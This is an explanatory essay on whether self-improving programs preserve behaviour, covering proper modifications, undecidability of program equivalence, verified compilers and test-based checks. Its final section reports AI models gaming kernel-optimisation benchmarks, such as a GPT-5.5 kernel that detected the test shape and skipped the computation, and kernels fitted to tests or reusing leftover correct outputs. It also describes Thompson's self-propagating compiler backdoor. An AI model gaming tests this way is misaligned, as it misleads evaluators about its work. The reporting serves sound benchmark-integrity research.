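# Recursive self-improvement and the preservation of behaviour when both code and inputs change

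## What does it mean for a self-improving program to keep its behaviour?

In recursive self-improvement, a computer program produces a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. Anyone who relies on such a program will want some of its behaviour to stay the same. The simplest rule is to accept a rewrite only if the new code gives the same outputs as the old. This rule is clear and very strict for a single routine, but it is harder to say what it requires of a program that goes on to use the time a rewrite saves.

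### Programs and the functions they compute

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. It takes an input, such as a number or a customer's order, and returns an output if it stops. The function that a program computes pairs every possible input with its output, if any. The function doesn't include the program's running time or the text of its code, so two programs can differ in every line and still compute the same function. For example, one program can sum the whole numbers from 1 to n by adding them in turn, while another calculates n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, both return 5,050, but the first uses 99 additions and the second uses one addition, one multiplication and one division.

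Some programs run forever on some inputs. The function pairs each such input with "does not stop" instead of an output, so a rewrite that runs forever where the old code returned an output computes a different function.

The boundary between a program and its input depends partly on how we describe them. If a route planner reads a street map from a file, the map is an input. If an engineer builds the map into the code instead, the planner returns the same routes from a smaller input. Time is harder to classify. A program that searches until its time is up may give different answers on slow and fast machines, even with the same code and the same request. Its output depends on the request alone only if the available time stays fixed. Otherwise, time is a second input, even if nobody listed it as one.

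### Where the idea of self-improvement comes from

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites papers of his from 1959, 1965 and 1970 for the "intelligence explosion". Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts this process from modest beginnings and can both learn new things and change its own architecture. Good's argument is about capability and leaves open which of the first machine's behaviours the later ones would share.

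People now use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In the older sense, which Yudkowsky used in 2008, a program edits the algorithm it is running on. In the newer sense, AI systems do the work of AI researchers, such as writing code, preparing training data and running experiments, and so help build a separate system that replaces them. The newer sense is much closer to current practice. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases in May 2026, though people still had to review that code and review had become a bottleneck.

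The two cases may differ in how easily a system's goals survive. A program that can read how it represents its own preferences could leave that part unchanged. Present AI models consist largely of numerical weights that are opaque to people and to the models themselves, so an AI that trains its replacement has much the same difficulty as a human engineer, and each generation could move a little further from the goals of the one before. This is plausible for goals, but preserving goals does not guarantee the same behaviour, because a program with unchanged goals can still act differently once it has more time to compute.

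A self-modifying system is a program that changes its own code or builds the program that replaces it. Its successor is the version that runs after the change. The same terms can be used in both cases because both raise the question of what the successor must preserve.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A self-modifying program rewrites its own code without necessarily improving, as some computer viruses do to escape detection while their underlying algorithm stays the same. A self-improving program tunes itself to a task, for instance by holding tournaments among candidate solutions, but the gains tend to shrink quickly. A recursively self-improving system also gets better at improving itself. Over generations, it might replace most of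 its source code, and Yampolskiy points out that it then becomes unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests regarding the system as building a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

Yampolskiy counts software as improved when it solves the same problems faster, makes fewer errors, or finds closer approximations to the best solution, provided the algorithm stays "functionally equivalent" from one generation to the next. If "functionally equivalent" means computing the same function, only speed can improve, because an algorithm that makes fewer errors or finds a closer approximation returns different outputs. The other two improvements require a looser meaning of equivalence.

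A self-improving system also has to judge its changes from inside the world they affect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of their own environment, discusses this problem. Such an agent is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The problem is how the agent can be sure, as it finds more ways to improve itself, that it makes only the changes it would want. One option is to allow no change in behaviour at all.

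### The proposal to allow only proper modifications

A physicist worked out this answer in a short post on an internet forum, and the version of the problem used here comes from the discussion under that post. The post concerns a program that rewrites itself to run faster. Here, p(x) is the output of the old code on input x, and q(x) is the output of the new code on the same input.

- The change is a *proper modification* if q(x) = p(x) for every possible input x.
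- It is an *optimisation* if the new code takes less time on average over typical inputs.
- It is a *strict optimisation* if the new code takes less time on every input.

"Every possible input" is a strict condition, as the adding program shows. Suppose both versions store their numbers in 32 binary digits, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295, and that anything larger wraps round from zero. The two versions agree for every n up to 65,535. At n = 65,536 the loop returns 2,147,516,416, which is correct. The formula computes n(n+1) before halving it, and that product is too large to fit, so the program returns 32,768. Replacing the loop with the formula is therefore not a proper modification on this machine, even though it looks like textbook algebra.

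The definition of an optimisation has a different weakness, which is that the "typical inputs" can change. Suppose the old routine always takes 8 milliseconds (ms), and the new one takes 2 ms on nine inputs out of ten and 20 ms on the tenth. The new average is 3.8 ms, so the change is an optimisation, though not a strict one. If the slow inputs later make up half of the total, the average rises to 11 ms and the new code is worse than the old, even though nobody has changed it. How often each input turns up affects whether a change is worth making, but not whether it is proper.

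The post then applies the definitions to "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably acts for humanity's good. A Friendly AI must still be Friendly after optimising itself, so the post concludes that it can make only proper modifications.

If being Friendly depends only on which outputs a program gives to which inputs, then a change that alters no output cannot alter Friendliness. Proper modification is therefore sufficient to preserve Friendliness, at least while only the code changes. The post claims that it is necessary, which does not follow. A commenter gave the example of two sorting methods that arrange tied items differently. An engineer can safely exchange one for the other if no other part of the program depends on the order of ties. The same commenter mentioned a chess program that searches as deep as it can in a set time. A faster search may lead it to a different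 move, which its owner will welcome if it is the best move the deeper search found.

Another commenter asked the post's author why the stricter view should apply only to Friendly systems, since any AI with goals has a reason to pass them on intact. He answered that Friendliness is a special and restrictive category. An unfriendly AI is still unfriendly if its outputs change, he argued, but no AI whose outputs change under optimisation can be Friendly. The restrictiveness is a fair reason for caution, because if few patterns of behaviour are acceptable, an arbitrary change will probably lead to an unacceptable one. But this does not show that every change would, and the changes in question are not arbitrary, because somebody selects them.

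Much of the post deals with whether anyone could enforce the rule, since no general procedure can decide whether any two programs compute the same function. Even with a perfect check, the rule would have an odd consequence for recursive self-improvement. Suppose the self-modifying system is an optimiser, a program that takes in code and returns faster code, and it accepts only proper modifications of itself. Given the same code to work on, its successor will find exactly the improvements that the old version would have found, but it will finish sooner. Yampolskiy describes roughly how this might go when such a program works on its own source, with perhaps a 20% gain on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Under the rule, a system can get better at improving itself only through the time it saves. The objection that follows concerns what it does with that time.

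### Half of the problem

The commenter who raised the objection began by noting that an AI with limited computing power has to rely on approximate methods for many of its tasks. Many of these methods refine an answer repeatedly without ever reaching the exact value. For example, the usual way of computing the square root of 2 starts from 1 and at each step replaces the current guess g with the average of g and 2/g. Two steps give 1.416667 and three give 1.414216, while the true value, rounded to six decimal places, is 1.414214. If someone makes each step faster, should the program still stop after two steps, with the same error as before, and sit idle for the time saved, or should it use that time for a third step and return a more accurate but different number?

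The post's author replied that he meant optimisation for speed. The reason to speed up a routine is that it is holding back the rest of the system, so it should still stop where it always stopped, and the machine should move on to another waiting input.

The commenter did not think this answered the point. People want faster code so that they can use the time it saves to get different and better output. Showing that the new code gives the same output for the same input is therefore "only half of the problem". It does not show that a system stays stable over repeated self-improvement, because in any realistic use each improvement also changes the input.

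The author answered with an example of an AI that has two jobs. It calculates ballistic trajectories for an army of killer robots, and it works out its overall goals by "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. If the AI speeds up its ballistics code, it has more time to work out what humanity wants and may reach a different conclusion, which in this case is good. But the trajectories must stay exactly the same, because otherwise the robots would start to miss their targets. The author therefore distinguished between the output of the function being optimised, which must stay the same, and the output of the AI as a whole, which may differ.

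The distinction is useful, but it leaves a large gap in a rule that began as a way to keep an AI Friendly. In the example, the rule protects the gunnery but allows changes in the output of the component that decides what the army is for, and Friendliness depends on that component. The post had already exempted this component on the ground that its answers ought to change as the extrapolation proceeds. That is reasonable if more thinking brings the AI closer to what people want, but the equality check on the ballistics code provides no evidence that it does.

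The two jobs also interact. When the AI revises its goals, it may choose new targets, and the ballistics function then has to handle new distances and angles. The function remains the same, and a true proper modification will still give the right trajectories. A system's *induced inputs* are the inputs it receives because of its own speed, outputs and use. They can differ between versions even when an engineer has changed only the speed. Its *relevant outputs* are those that must not change, as opposed to those that may change or are meant to improve. The two kinds of output are easy to tell apart in the ballistics example because it assigns them to separate components in advance.

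### A dispatcher with ten milliseconds

Ordinary software is seldom divided so neatly. For example, a delivery company's dispatching program might have 10 ms for each decision. It takes a courier's current list of stops and returns the order to visit them in. A distance routine first computes the exact travel times between the addresses, which takes 8 ms. A route planner gets whatever time remains, in this case 2 ms, to try different orders of the stops. It keeps the best one it finds and returns it when the time is up. The planner is an *anytime algorithm*, which means it can be stopped at any moment and usually gives a better answer the longer it runs.

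The company then rewrites the distance routine. The new version takes 2 ms and returns the same travel times as the old one for every pair of addresses, so the change to the routine is both a proper modification and a strict optimisation. Nobody edits the planner, but it now has 8 ms instead of 2.

Let x be the list of stops, d(x) the travel times, and P(x, d(x), t) the order that the planner returns after t milliseconds. The dispatcher's output used to be P(x, d(x), 2) and is now P(x, d(x), 8). The function d has not changed, and neither has P, provided that time counts as one of its inputs. The dispatcher nevertheless computes a different function from lists of stops to routes, which shows that a system's function can change even when the function of each component stays the same.

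For example, suppose the planner tries ten orders per millisecond, always in the same sequence, and a courier has five stops, which can be visited in 120 possible orders. The old dispatcher tried 20 of them. The new one tries 80, including the original 20, so the new route can never be worse by the planner's own measure. If the best order among the first 20 takes 31 minutes and the best among the 80 takes 27, the courier saves four minutes. But the pharmacy has moved from second stop to fifth, and its parcel arrives later than before.

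The company could have avoided this by letting the machine idle after each decision. Each decision would then take 4 ms, and the new program would choose the same routes as the old one. Alternatively, the company could have followed the forum author's advice and moved straight on to the next courier, which would let one machine make 250 decisions a second instead of 100. The route for a given list of stops would still be the same, although a company that can dispatch faster may soon have different lists.

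Suppose the company chooses the longer planning time, as most presumably would. The dispatcher's travel times are then an obvious candidate for what should stay the same, but its routes are not, since the rewrite was meant to find better ones. Some properties fall between these two cases and are not the output of any single component: every address gets its visit, the answer arrives within 10 ms, no courier drives beyond the legal hours, and the pharmacy still gets its parcel at about the usual time. The old program may have met some of these by design and others only because it had no time to find a route that broke them.

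## Can a program establish that its rewritten code gives the same outputs?

In the dispatcher example, we assumed that the new distance routine returns the same travel times as the old one for every pair of addresses. A self-modifying system has to establish this kind of equivalence for its own code. For reasons that go back to the 1930s, nobody can build a tool that takes any two programs and reports whether they compute the same function. But a self-modifying system may not need such a tool, because it chooses which rewrites to consider.

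### Why no checker can handle every pair of programs

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program M ever stops when it runs on a given input w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every M and w. If some program H could, someone could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's output for D, so H is wrong about at least one program.

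Now suppose that somebody offers a program E that decides whether two programs compute the same function. For any M and w, we could use E as follows:

1. Write a program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and then prints 1.
2. Write a program L that ignores its input and loops forever.
3. Use E to compare N with L.

If M stops on w, N then prints 1 for every input, so N and L differ on every input. If M never stops on w, N never prints anything, so N and L have the same result, "does not stop", for every input. We could therefore use E's verdict to determine whether M stops on w. We don't have to run N to get this verdict, since step 1 only copies M and w into the text of a new program. E would solve the halting problem, so E cannot exist. Poremba and Bun (2026) use the same input-ignoring machine in their lecture slides, *Theory of Computation*, to show that no algorithm can tell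 whether a machine accepts any input at all, and they derive the limit on checking equality from that result.

E would have to settle problems as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose M checks these even numbers in turn and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Then N computes the same function as an endless loop exactly if the conjecture is true, so E would settle it by comparing two programs of a few lines each.

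The limit remains even for programs that always stop, as long as their inputs can be arbitrarily large. One such program receives a number t, runs M on w for t steps, and prints 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. It gives the same outputs as a program that always prints 0 exactly when M never stops on w, so a checker that could compare these two programs would again solve the halting problem.

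For such programs, we can at least find any difference by trying t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For programs in general, even this fails, because one program may still be running on an input where the other has already answered. Datta (2020) notes that no procedure is certain to eventually confirm every equality, or to expose every inequality. If every equality had a proof in some reliable formal system, a program could confirm each one by listing all proofs in order of length until it found the right one. No program can confirm every equality, so some pairs of programs are equal but have no proof of it in that system.

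Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the limit applies to almost every question about what programs compute. In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on the function a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide from a program's code whether it has such a property. The proof changes N slightly. Suppose the endless loop lacks the property and some program q has it. Let N run M on w and then run q on N's own input. N has the property exactly if M stops on w. If the endless loop has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

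"Computes the same function as the present code" is a property of this kind. Rice's theorem applies to each old program separately, so holding the old program fixed doesn't make the task narrow enough. One commenter under the forum post had argued that a self-improving system only has to compare its old code with its optimised code, which is a much narrower task than comparing two arbitrary programs. His second reply was better. He said that not every pair of programs can be the "before" and "after" of an optimisation, and that a problem nobody can solve for all pairs may be easy for the pairs that a particular process produces. Rice also allowed for this, adding that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

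### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking none of these proofs applies to them. If a routine always stops and its input has a fixed length, a checker can run the old and new versions on every possible input. The forum post makes this point and also acknowledges how little it helps. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion checks per second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years. The same machine would need just over four seconds for a routine that takes a single 32-bit number, and 585 years for one that takes two.

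Finite memory also makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But a counter that reaches 2^m needs slightly more than m bits, so a system can't run this test on a successor that fills the same memory as itself. More generally, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that establishing a property of a finite computer in this way takes a much larger computer, which would itself need an even larger one to check it. They suggest restricting systems so that a check has to cover something like 2^80 possibilities instead of 2^1,000,000. At a billion checks per second, 2^80 checks would still take 38 million years, or 38 years on a million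 machines.

A proof can cover all these inputs without testing each one, just as we can know that x + y equals y + x without adding every pair of 64-bit numbers. Comparing the old and new code is manageable when they share some structure, and a system can choose rewrites that preserve that structure.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

Another commenter focused on the choice of rewrites, pointing out that finding *some* program that computes the same function as a given one is much easier than judging whether two programs supplied by someone else are equivalent. A third commenter proved this in two lines by running a program that does nothing before the original, which gives a new program with the same outputs. This change improves nothing, but programmers routinely make small changes that preserve outputs, and their editing tools make some of them automatically.

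A self-modifying system could follow the same policy. It would generate a rewrite and a proof that the outputs stay the same, pass both to a proof checker, and install the rewrite only if every step of the proof is valid. If the search for a proof exceeded a time limit, the system would discard the rewrite and try another.

A checker like this is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a rewrite that changes an output. It is not *complete*, because it also rejects some harmless rewrites. The halting problem rules out a checker that is sound and complete and always gives an answer, but it allows a sound checker that sometimes gives up. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The value of the policy depends on how many useful rewrites come with proofs, and no theorem of computability determines that number.

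The post's author thought it might be small. He argued that a useful AI would not be confined to human techniques and could arrive at completely bizarre code by trial and error. His example was a circuit that a computer-controlled search had evolved to tell high frequencies from low ones, and that no engineer would have designed. Such a system would find the improvement first and then need the proof. The commenter replied that an AI would not use a technique whose results it couldn't verify, and that its code would have a structure the AI could follow, however strange it looked to people.

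The reply assumes a fairly sensible AI. A program can find working code by search without it or anyone else being able to explain why the code works, and a developer in a hurry may well install it. One participant said that looking for a proof is probably the slowest way to improve and is unlikely to win a race. The author accepted this but did not think it justified dropping the requirement. The slowness of proof matters in a race, but it does not make an unproved rewrite any safer.

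If the system may also rewrite its proof checker, it faces another obstacle, related to Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems that reason about their own proofs.

### Rewrite rules

The simplest source of proofs is a set of rewrite rules proved in advance. One rule might replace x × 2 with x + x. Most rules need conditions. Replacing x × 0 with 0 is safe if x is a stored whole number, but if x is a call to a routine that never returns, the old code runs forever and the new code returns 0. Regrouping (a + b) + c as a + (b + c) is safe for whole numbers that wrap around on overflow, but not for floating-point numbers, because their sums are rounded. With a = 10^16, b = −10^16 and c = 1, standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 for the first grouping and 0 for the second.

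Once someone has proved that the rewrite rules preserve a program's outputs, a system can apply them any number of times. If the second version gives the same outputs as the first on every input, and the third gives the same outputs as the second, then the third also matches the first. The same holds after a thousand rewrites, because each version matches the one before it exactly and no small errors accumulate.

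A system can also replace a component of a larger program with one that gives the same outputs, provided that the rest of the program uses only those outputs. The dispatcher did not meet this condition because its route planner also used the time left over.

Any sound collection of rewrite rules misses some of a program's equivalents. Rice showed that no procedure can list all the programs that produce exactly a given set of numbers, or all those that compute a given function. If sound rules could reach every equivalent of a program, applying them in every possible order would be such a procedure.

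### Checking one translation at a time

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a machine can run, and it usually rewrites the code to run faster. Proving that a compiler is correct for every program it might translate is hard. In *translation validation*, a separate tool instead tries to prove, for each translation, that the compiled code behaves the same as the original.

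A small example is the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, again on the 32-bit machine. The old code starts a total at 0 and, while n is above 0, adds n to the total and subtracts 1 from n. The new code halves whichever of n and n+1 is even, then multiplies the result by the other to get its answer, f(n). Halving first avoids the overflow that made the formula n(n+1)/2 fail.

To connect the two programs, a validator can look for a quantity that the loop never changes. Here it is the total plus f(n). Before the loop, this equals f(n) for the original n, because the total is 0. After the loop it equals the total, because n is 0 and f(0) = 0. If no pass through the loop alters it, the old and new answers must be the same. Each pass adds n to the total and lowers n by 1, so the validator has to show that f(n) = n + f(n−1) for every n above 0:

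- If n = 2k, then f(n) = k(2k+1) and f(n−1) = k(2k−1). The difference is 2k, which is n.
- If n = 2k+1, then f(n) = (2k+1)(k+1) and f(n−1) = k(2k+1). The difference is 2k+1, which is n.

The algebra is right, but the second case assumes that the machine gets k+1 when it halves n+1. At n = 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, n+1 wraps round to 0, so the new code returns 0 while the loop returns 2,147,483,648. The new code is wrong for only this one of the 4,294,967,296 inputs, but the validator can't complete the proof and rejects the change. If the new code computes (n−1)/2 + 1 instead, nothing overflows and the validator can complete the proof. The proof doesn't get longer with 64-bit numbers, though trying every input would take centuries.

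Researchers have used this method to compare the machine code of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 9,500 lines of C, with its source. They compiled it with an ordinary version of GCC, a widely used free compiler that had not been proved correct. Their tool verified all the functions covered by the kernel's earlier proof at a moderate level of optimisation, and most of them at a higher level. A failed check doesn't always mean that the compiler made a mistake, since the tool may not have found a proof.

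### Verified compilers

A whole compiler can also be proved correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, did this for CompCert, a C compiler, and verified their proof with a proof checker. Roughly, the theorem is that if CompCert produces machine code for a program with a well-defined meaning, the machine code behaves in a way that C allows for that program. "Behaves" here covers the program's exchanges with the outside world and whether it eventually stops.

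This is a little weaker than the equality that defines a proper modification. C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler, such as which routine to run first in f() + g(). If the source program makes an error for which C defines no result, such as reading past the end of a list, the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards.

The theorem's definition of behaviour also excludes running time, and it treats clock readings as input from the outside world. Suppose the company compiled its dispatcher with CompCert and got faster code. Given the same clock readings, the compiled program would choose a route that the source code allows. But faster code reads the clock at different times, so it may choose a different route without violating the theorem.

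CompCert's proof seems to have been worth the effort. Researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found some early errors in parts that the proof did not cover, but by early 2011 they could find no case where the development version produced wrong code.

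CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, comes closer to self-modification because it can compile itself. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler. The theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which the idealised source program never does, so memory, like time, can affect the output even when the translation is correct.

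### A compiler that compiles itself

GCC has no such proof, but its developers have long used a check that involves self-compilation. Let s be the source code of a new version of GCC. The build has three stages:

1. An existing compiler translates s. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. The stage 1 compiler translates s. The result is the stage 2 compiler.
3. The stage 2 compiler translates s. The result is the stage 3 compiler.

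The build then compares stages 2 and 3, which should consist of the same machine code. Stage 1 may look different, because another compiler produced it. But if that compiler worked correctly, stage 1 does what s prescribes, though perhaps more slowly. Stage 2 should also do what s prescribes. Stages 1 and 2 both receive s as input, so their outputs, stages 2 and 3, should be identical. A mismatch means that something is wrong. One of the compilers may have mistranslated s, or the output may depend on something accidental, such as where the data was stored in memory.

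A match shows that stages 1 and 2 give the same output for one large and demanding input, but not that they do so for every other program, or that either is correct. Suppose s contains a wrong rule for dividing negative numbers, and GCC never divides a negative number while compiling. All the stages will then contain the wrong rule, and stages 2 and 3 will still match.

The stages can also match when the compiler has been sabotaged. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that detects when it is compiling its own source and inserts hidden code into the result. That code does the same in the next generation, so the change survives every rebuild even though the source looks clean and the stages match. One defence is to repeat the build starting from an unrelated compiler. If that compiler is sound and the build is repeatable,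 the new stage 2 should be identical to the suspect one, and any difference needs an explanation.

Stage 2 may run faster than stage 1, but it translates s into the same code, so a fourth or fifth stage would bring no improvement unless somebody changes s.

### Does a safety property survive the next change?

A 2026 preprint applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which it models as an operator that takes the code of any system and returns the code of its successor. For a safety property P, it examines whether an algorithm can decide when a system and its successor either both have P or both lack it.

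The preprint proves that, under three conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the operator leaves its status unchanged, meaning that the system and its successor either both have property P or both lack it. First, what the successor computes may depend only on what the old system computes. Second, a program that loops forever must lack P, and so must its successor. Third, at least one system with P must have a successor without it. Having an unchanged status is then a property of the function a system computes, and some systems have this property while others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies.

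The preprint's theorem doesn't establish its conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether safety will survive even if we know that the present version is safe. In the preprint's example, P is the property of stopping on every input, and the operator returns a successor that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the present version has P therefore knows that the successor lacks it, so the only difficulty is finding out whether the present version has P.

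Another operator does support the stronger conclusion. It acts on systems that always stop and print a description of some program M and input w, and it returns a successor that runs M on w and then prints 1. Every original system has P, but its successor has P if and only if M stops on w, so predicting in general whether the successor has P would solve the halting problem.

The preprint also claims that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This claim has some merit for an unrestricted operator, but particular designs can be exceptions. Suppose each new dispatcher tries more orders of the stops than the last, always up to some fixed number, and every version ends with the same short routine. This routine returns the chosen route if it visits every address and otherwise returns the stops in their original order. The versions can compute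 different functions, but their routes all visit every address. One proof about the final routine establishes this for every version, provided the system can't rewrite that routine. The preprint allows for restrictions like this but says they reduce the system's freedom to improve itself.

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems this way from the start. They accept that no method can assess every possible AI, but note that a finite set of components with proven properties can generate an unlimited number of systems with the same properties. In one of their designs, which resembles the dispatcher's final routine, a "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a pre-approved one. This works for any system that is certain to stop, but they consider writing the judge the main difficulty.

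They also want every AI system to stop within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. An agent that runs the network in a loop until it reaches some goal may never stop, leaving the judge no final output to examine. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. Their title somewhat overstates what halting achieves, since the program that ran M for t steps always halted and still had undecidable properties. Their argument also needs inputs of a fixed length. They are clear that even when a question is decidable, the answer may be unwelcome, because a system that always halts may be provably unsafe.

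According to the preprint, a finite check is not enough because it covers only one configuration, and a self-improving system may move to a larger one. The argument relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. This rules out a universal method, but a particular design may still have a proof that works at every size. For example, the proof about adding the numbers from 1 to n was the same for 32 and 64 bits.

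The dispatcher's routes would also have stayed the same if the planner had used a counter to stop after 20 orders instead of stopping after 2 ms. An ordinary proof that the rewritten distance routine gives the same outputs as the original would then be enough to show that the whole program does too.

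## What do tests on fixed inputs show?

Most programmers who rewrite a routine have no proof that the new code is equivalent to the old, so they run tests. A test gives both versions the same input and compares their outputs. The old code's output serves as the expected answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand. If every output matches, the two versions have *fixed-input equality*, which means they agree on a set of inputs chosen before the change.

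Tests on fixed inputs show whether behaviour is preserved on those inputs, as long as nothing else, such as the available time, affects the output. Whether the results support any conclusion about other inputs depends on where the tests came from.

### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery company has no proof that its new distance routine matches the old one. It picks 3,000 lists of stops at random from those its couriers get, runs both routines on each list, and finds no difference. Let p be the share of such lists on which the routines differ. The routines agree on one random list with probability 1 − p, and on all of n independent lists with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

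This rule is called the *rule of three*, and with 3,000 clean tests it gives a bound of 0.1%. If the routines differed on more than 0.1% of lists, 3,000 tests would show a difference at least 95% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that this particular rewrite is within the bound, because that also depends on how good the programmer's rewrites usually are.

A failure rate of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a program that makes 100 decisions a second, since it allows a wrong set of travel times every ten seconds. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need about 26 million clean tests. At 10 ms for each pair of runs, the tests would take three days, which seems well worth it.

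The calculation assumes that future lists come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose one list in 100,000 includes an address on an island. The 3,000 tests will probably contain no such list, so a routine that ignores ferry times will pass. The bound is still correct because these lists are rare. But if the company wins a contract on the islands, such lists might make up a fifth of its work, and the 3,000 passes provide no evidence about them. If it wins the contract because its dispatcher has become faster, these lists are induced inputs.

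The calculation also assumes that the programmer finished the code before anyone drew the tests. If she keeps editing until all 3,000 tests pass, they will pass whether or not p is small. In the extreme case, the new routine is just a table of the 3,000 stored answers, which a few fresh tests would reveal.

Even fresh random tests are poor at finding rare errors. The sum formula that failed on a single 32-bit number would almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, but an engineer who tried the largest possible number would find the error immediately. Good test suites contain many hand-picked inputs for this reason, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the number of passes.

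### Kernels that pass without doing the work

Several benchmarks ask AI models to make code faster without changing its results, which is close to what a self-modifying system does when it looks for a faster successor. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For each task, a model must write a *kernel*, a low-level program that does the same computation on a graphics processor. The score is the percentage of kernels that are correct and faster than the original by a chosen factor. To check correctness, the benchmark runs the kernel and the original on the same random inputs and compares their outputs, with a small tolerance for rounding.

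This check had several flaws, including one in the program that runs the tests. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model on these tasks, found that the program ran the original just before the new kernel, which could then be given the same block of memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answers, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass.

Another weakness of the benchmark was that its random inputs varied in value but always had the same shape and memory layout. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sampled three kernels for each of the simplest tasks, had an AI model look for flaws and write a test for each one, and then checked those tests by hand. It found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

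The values also covered too narrow a range. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KernelBench-Verified* that they all lay between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. It would also have passed a million more tests of the same kind, and the rule of three would then have put the failure rate below three in a million. That bound would be correct for inputs between 0 and 1, but the kernel is wrong for every array of that shape that contains a negative number. Varying the shape wouldn't have exposed the error, because the kernel falls back to correct code for all other shapes.

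Zhang and colleagues therefore reran the tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Across seven models, these hidden tests affected the results on 14% of the problems. They also switched on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch, which most users would have on. With both corrections, GPT-5.5 still produced at least one correct kernel in five attempts for 98.4% of the problems, but the average speed of its best correct kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Most of the inflated speed came from the slow PyTorch baseline rather than from wrong answers.

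Some shortcuts still got through. Two AI judges examined the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed these six and found that two were legitimate and four were fitted to the tests. Those four are under 1% of the 453, but the count leaves out any shortcut that either judge missed. The hidden tests are also fixed, so a later model could learn to expect them.

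Another benchmark, *KernelGenBench* (2026), screens submissions for shortcuts before it scores them. Its checks caught 13 kernels when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. Some of these kernels called the existing library routine they were supposed to replace. This leaves the output unchanged, so comparing outputs would not have caught them.

### Speeding up whole libraries

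In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They searched the histories of ten open-source codebases for changes in which an expert had made the code much faster, and kept 102 of them. An AI agent gets the code from before the change and a script whose running time it should reduce. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the agent must keep the code functionally equivalent and not tailor it to the script's inputs. The benchmark then runs a set of realistic workloads and checks the outputs. A patch succeeds if it passes every check and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

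In 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the *GSO* tasks. Claude 4's patches were correct on 70% of them when speed was ignored. A patch that changes nothing would also count as correct, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model preserves behaviour when it makes large changes. Scores have risen a lot since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%.

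Other benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 found that keeping code working is easier than speeding it up. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) checks correctness on 498 tasks with each library's own unit tests, and the agents it evaluated averaged less than 0.23 times the expert speed-up. In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak (2026) found that letting agents explore the codebase made their patches correct much more often but no faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a study of 65 Java tasks in which about a third of the plausible patches brought no measurable gain. Some patches may pass an equality check mainly because they do little.

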